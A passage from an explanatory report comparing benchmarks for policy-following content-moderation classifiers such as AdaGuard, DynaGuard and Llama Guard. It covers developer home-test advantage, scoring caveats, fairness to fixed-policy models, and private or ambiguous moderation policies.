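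A general-purpose Mistral model scored 0.35 on the same posts. Majumdar and colleagues call it Shieldstral's base model, but the model they list has 24 billion parameters, and Calvi and colleagues built Shieldstral on the much smaller Ministral-3B. The comparison therefore does not show that safety training made the model worse.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that judges AI agents' actions under policies of 1 to 100 rules. They tested it on their own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, and on the DynaGuard developers' benchmark, DynaBench. The table shows percent accuracy at deciding whether any rule was broken.

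| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the test their own developers built (AdaptiveSafety and DynaBench, respectively). GPT-5.2, which has no connection to either team, comes second on AdaptiveSafety and first on DynaBench. Part of each classifier's advantage on its own test is legitimate, because AdaGuard's developers trained it to judge agents' actions and DynaGuard's trained theirs on conversations. A test that resembles the intended use and comes from neither developer would be a better guide for a buyer.

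AdaGuard-8B also named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1 percent of AdaptiveSafety's cases. Half of all the cases break no rule, so the right answer is an empty list. On the other half, AdaGuard's score works out to about 57 percent. GPT-5.5 scored far below 77.1 percent on *SafePyramid*, but an exact match is much harder there because the conversations break between five and seven rules on average.

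### Following instructions or recognizing harm

Critics can object that these tests measure how well a model follows instructions, not how well it recognizes harm. Zhang, He and colleagues make this objection to DynaBench, where one rule is "Never use emojis." The same objection could be made to the fictional concepts in *SafePyramid*, which are designed to make knowledge of real harms useless.

Applying a harm policy, however, requires both understanding its rules and recognizing harmful content. A classifier can fail by missing a coded threat even if it fully understands the rule against threats, or by ignoring the policy's exception for fiction even if it recognizes every threat. Bluesky's policy requires both skills, so the objection is weak for ModerationBench. It is much stronger for emoji rules, and testers could address it by reporting scores for harm rules and other rules separately.

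A classifier that follows every policy it is given would also follow a bad one. Zhang, Peng and Loftin want models to reject policies that promote harm but accept legitimate differences, such as an adult site's decision to allow legal sexual content. They treat this as a separate question, and their test measures only whether a model applies the criterion it receives.

### Fairness to fixed-policy classifiers

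Tests of this kind also put fixed-policy classifiers at a disadvantage, as Llama Guard 3's low score on DynaBench showed. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3Guard the written policy for each DynaBench case, but it kept using its built-in categories, and the 8-billion-parameter version caught only 2 percent of the violations.

But a buyer who needs to change the rules should know about this limit. Such tests can also check a developer's claims. Piao and colleagues point out that LlavaGuard's developers advertise the image classifier as configurable but trained and tested it under only one policy.

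Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 in the Bluesky study, where it applied Meta's policy to posts labeled under Bluesky's. The score reflects the mismatch between the policies as well as the classifier's skill, so using it to rank the classifier's general quality is unfair. A tester can avoid this by also testing each classifier on content labeled under its own policy, which the Bluesky study did not do.

### Private and unclear policies

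Testers need policies that are public and clear, and many real ones are neither. Bluesky does not publish the rules that its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so Majumdar and colleagues instead used short notes based on the company's transparency report. For the labels that Bluesky applies automatically, they had a language model write rules from the documentation of Hive, the company whose software Bluesky uses. The models may therefore have followed a somewhat different policy from the one Bluesky applies.

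A tester can write a new policy instead, but the results may not apply to a platform with unusual private rules, such as Taboola's rules for financial ads. Such a platform can run the same kind of test internally. But if it publishes only the scores, as OpenAI did for its test with several policies at once, outsiders cannot check the labels or the policy wording.

A published policy can also be unclear. Two general-purpose models given Bluesky's full policy disagreed about a post saying that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. One classified it as a threat and the other as a political opinion, and each could quote a rule in support. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such disputes, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27).

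Some test builders, including Zhang, He and colleagues, drop any case that their reviewers find ambiguous. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test easier than real moderation, where someone still has to decide what to do with ambiguous posts. Reporting these cases separately would show how often the policy doesn't determine the right label.
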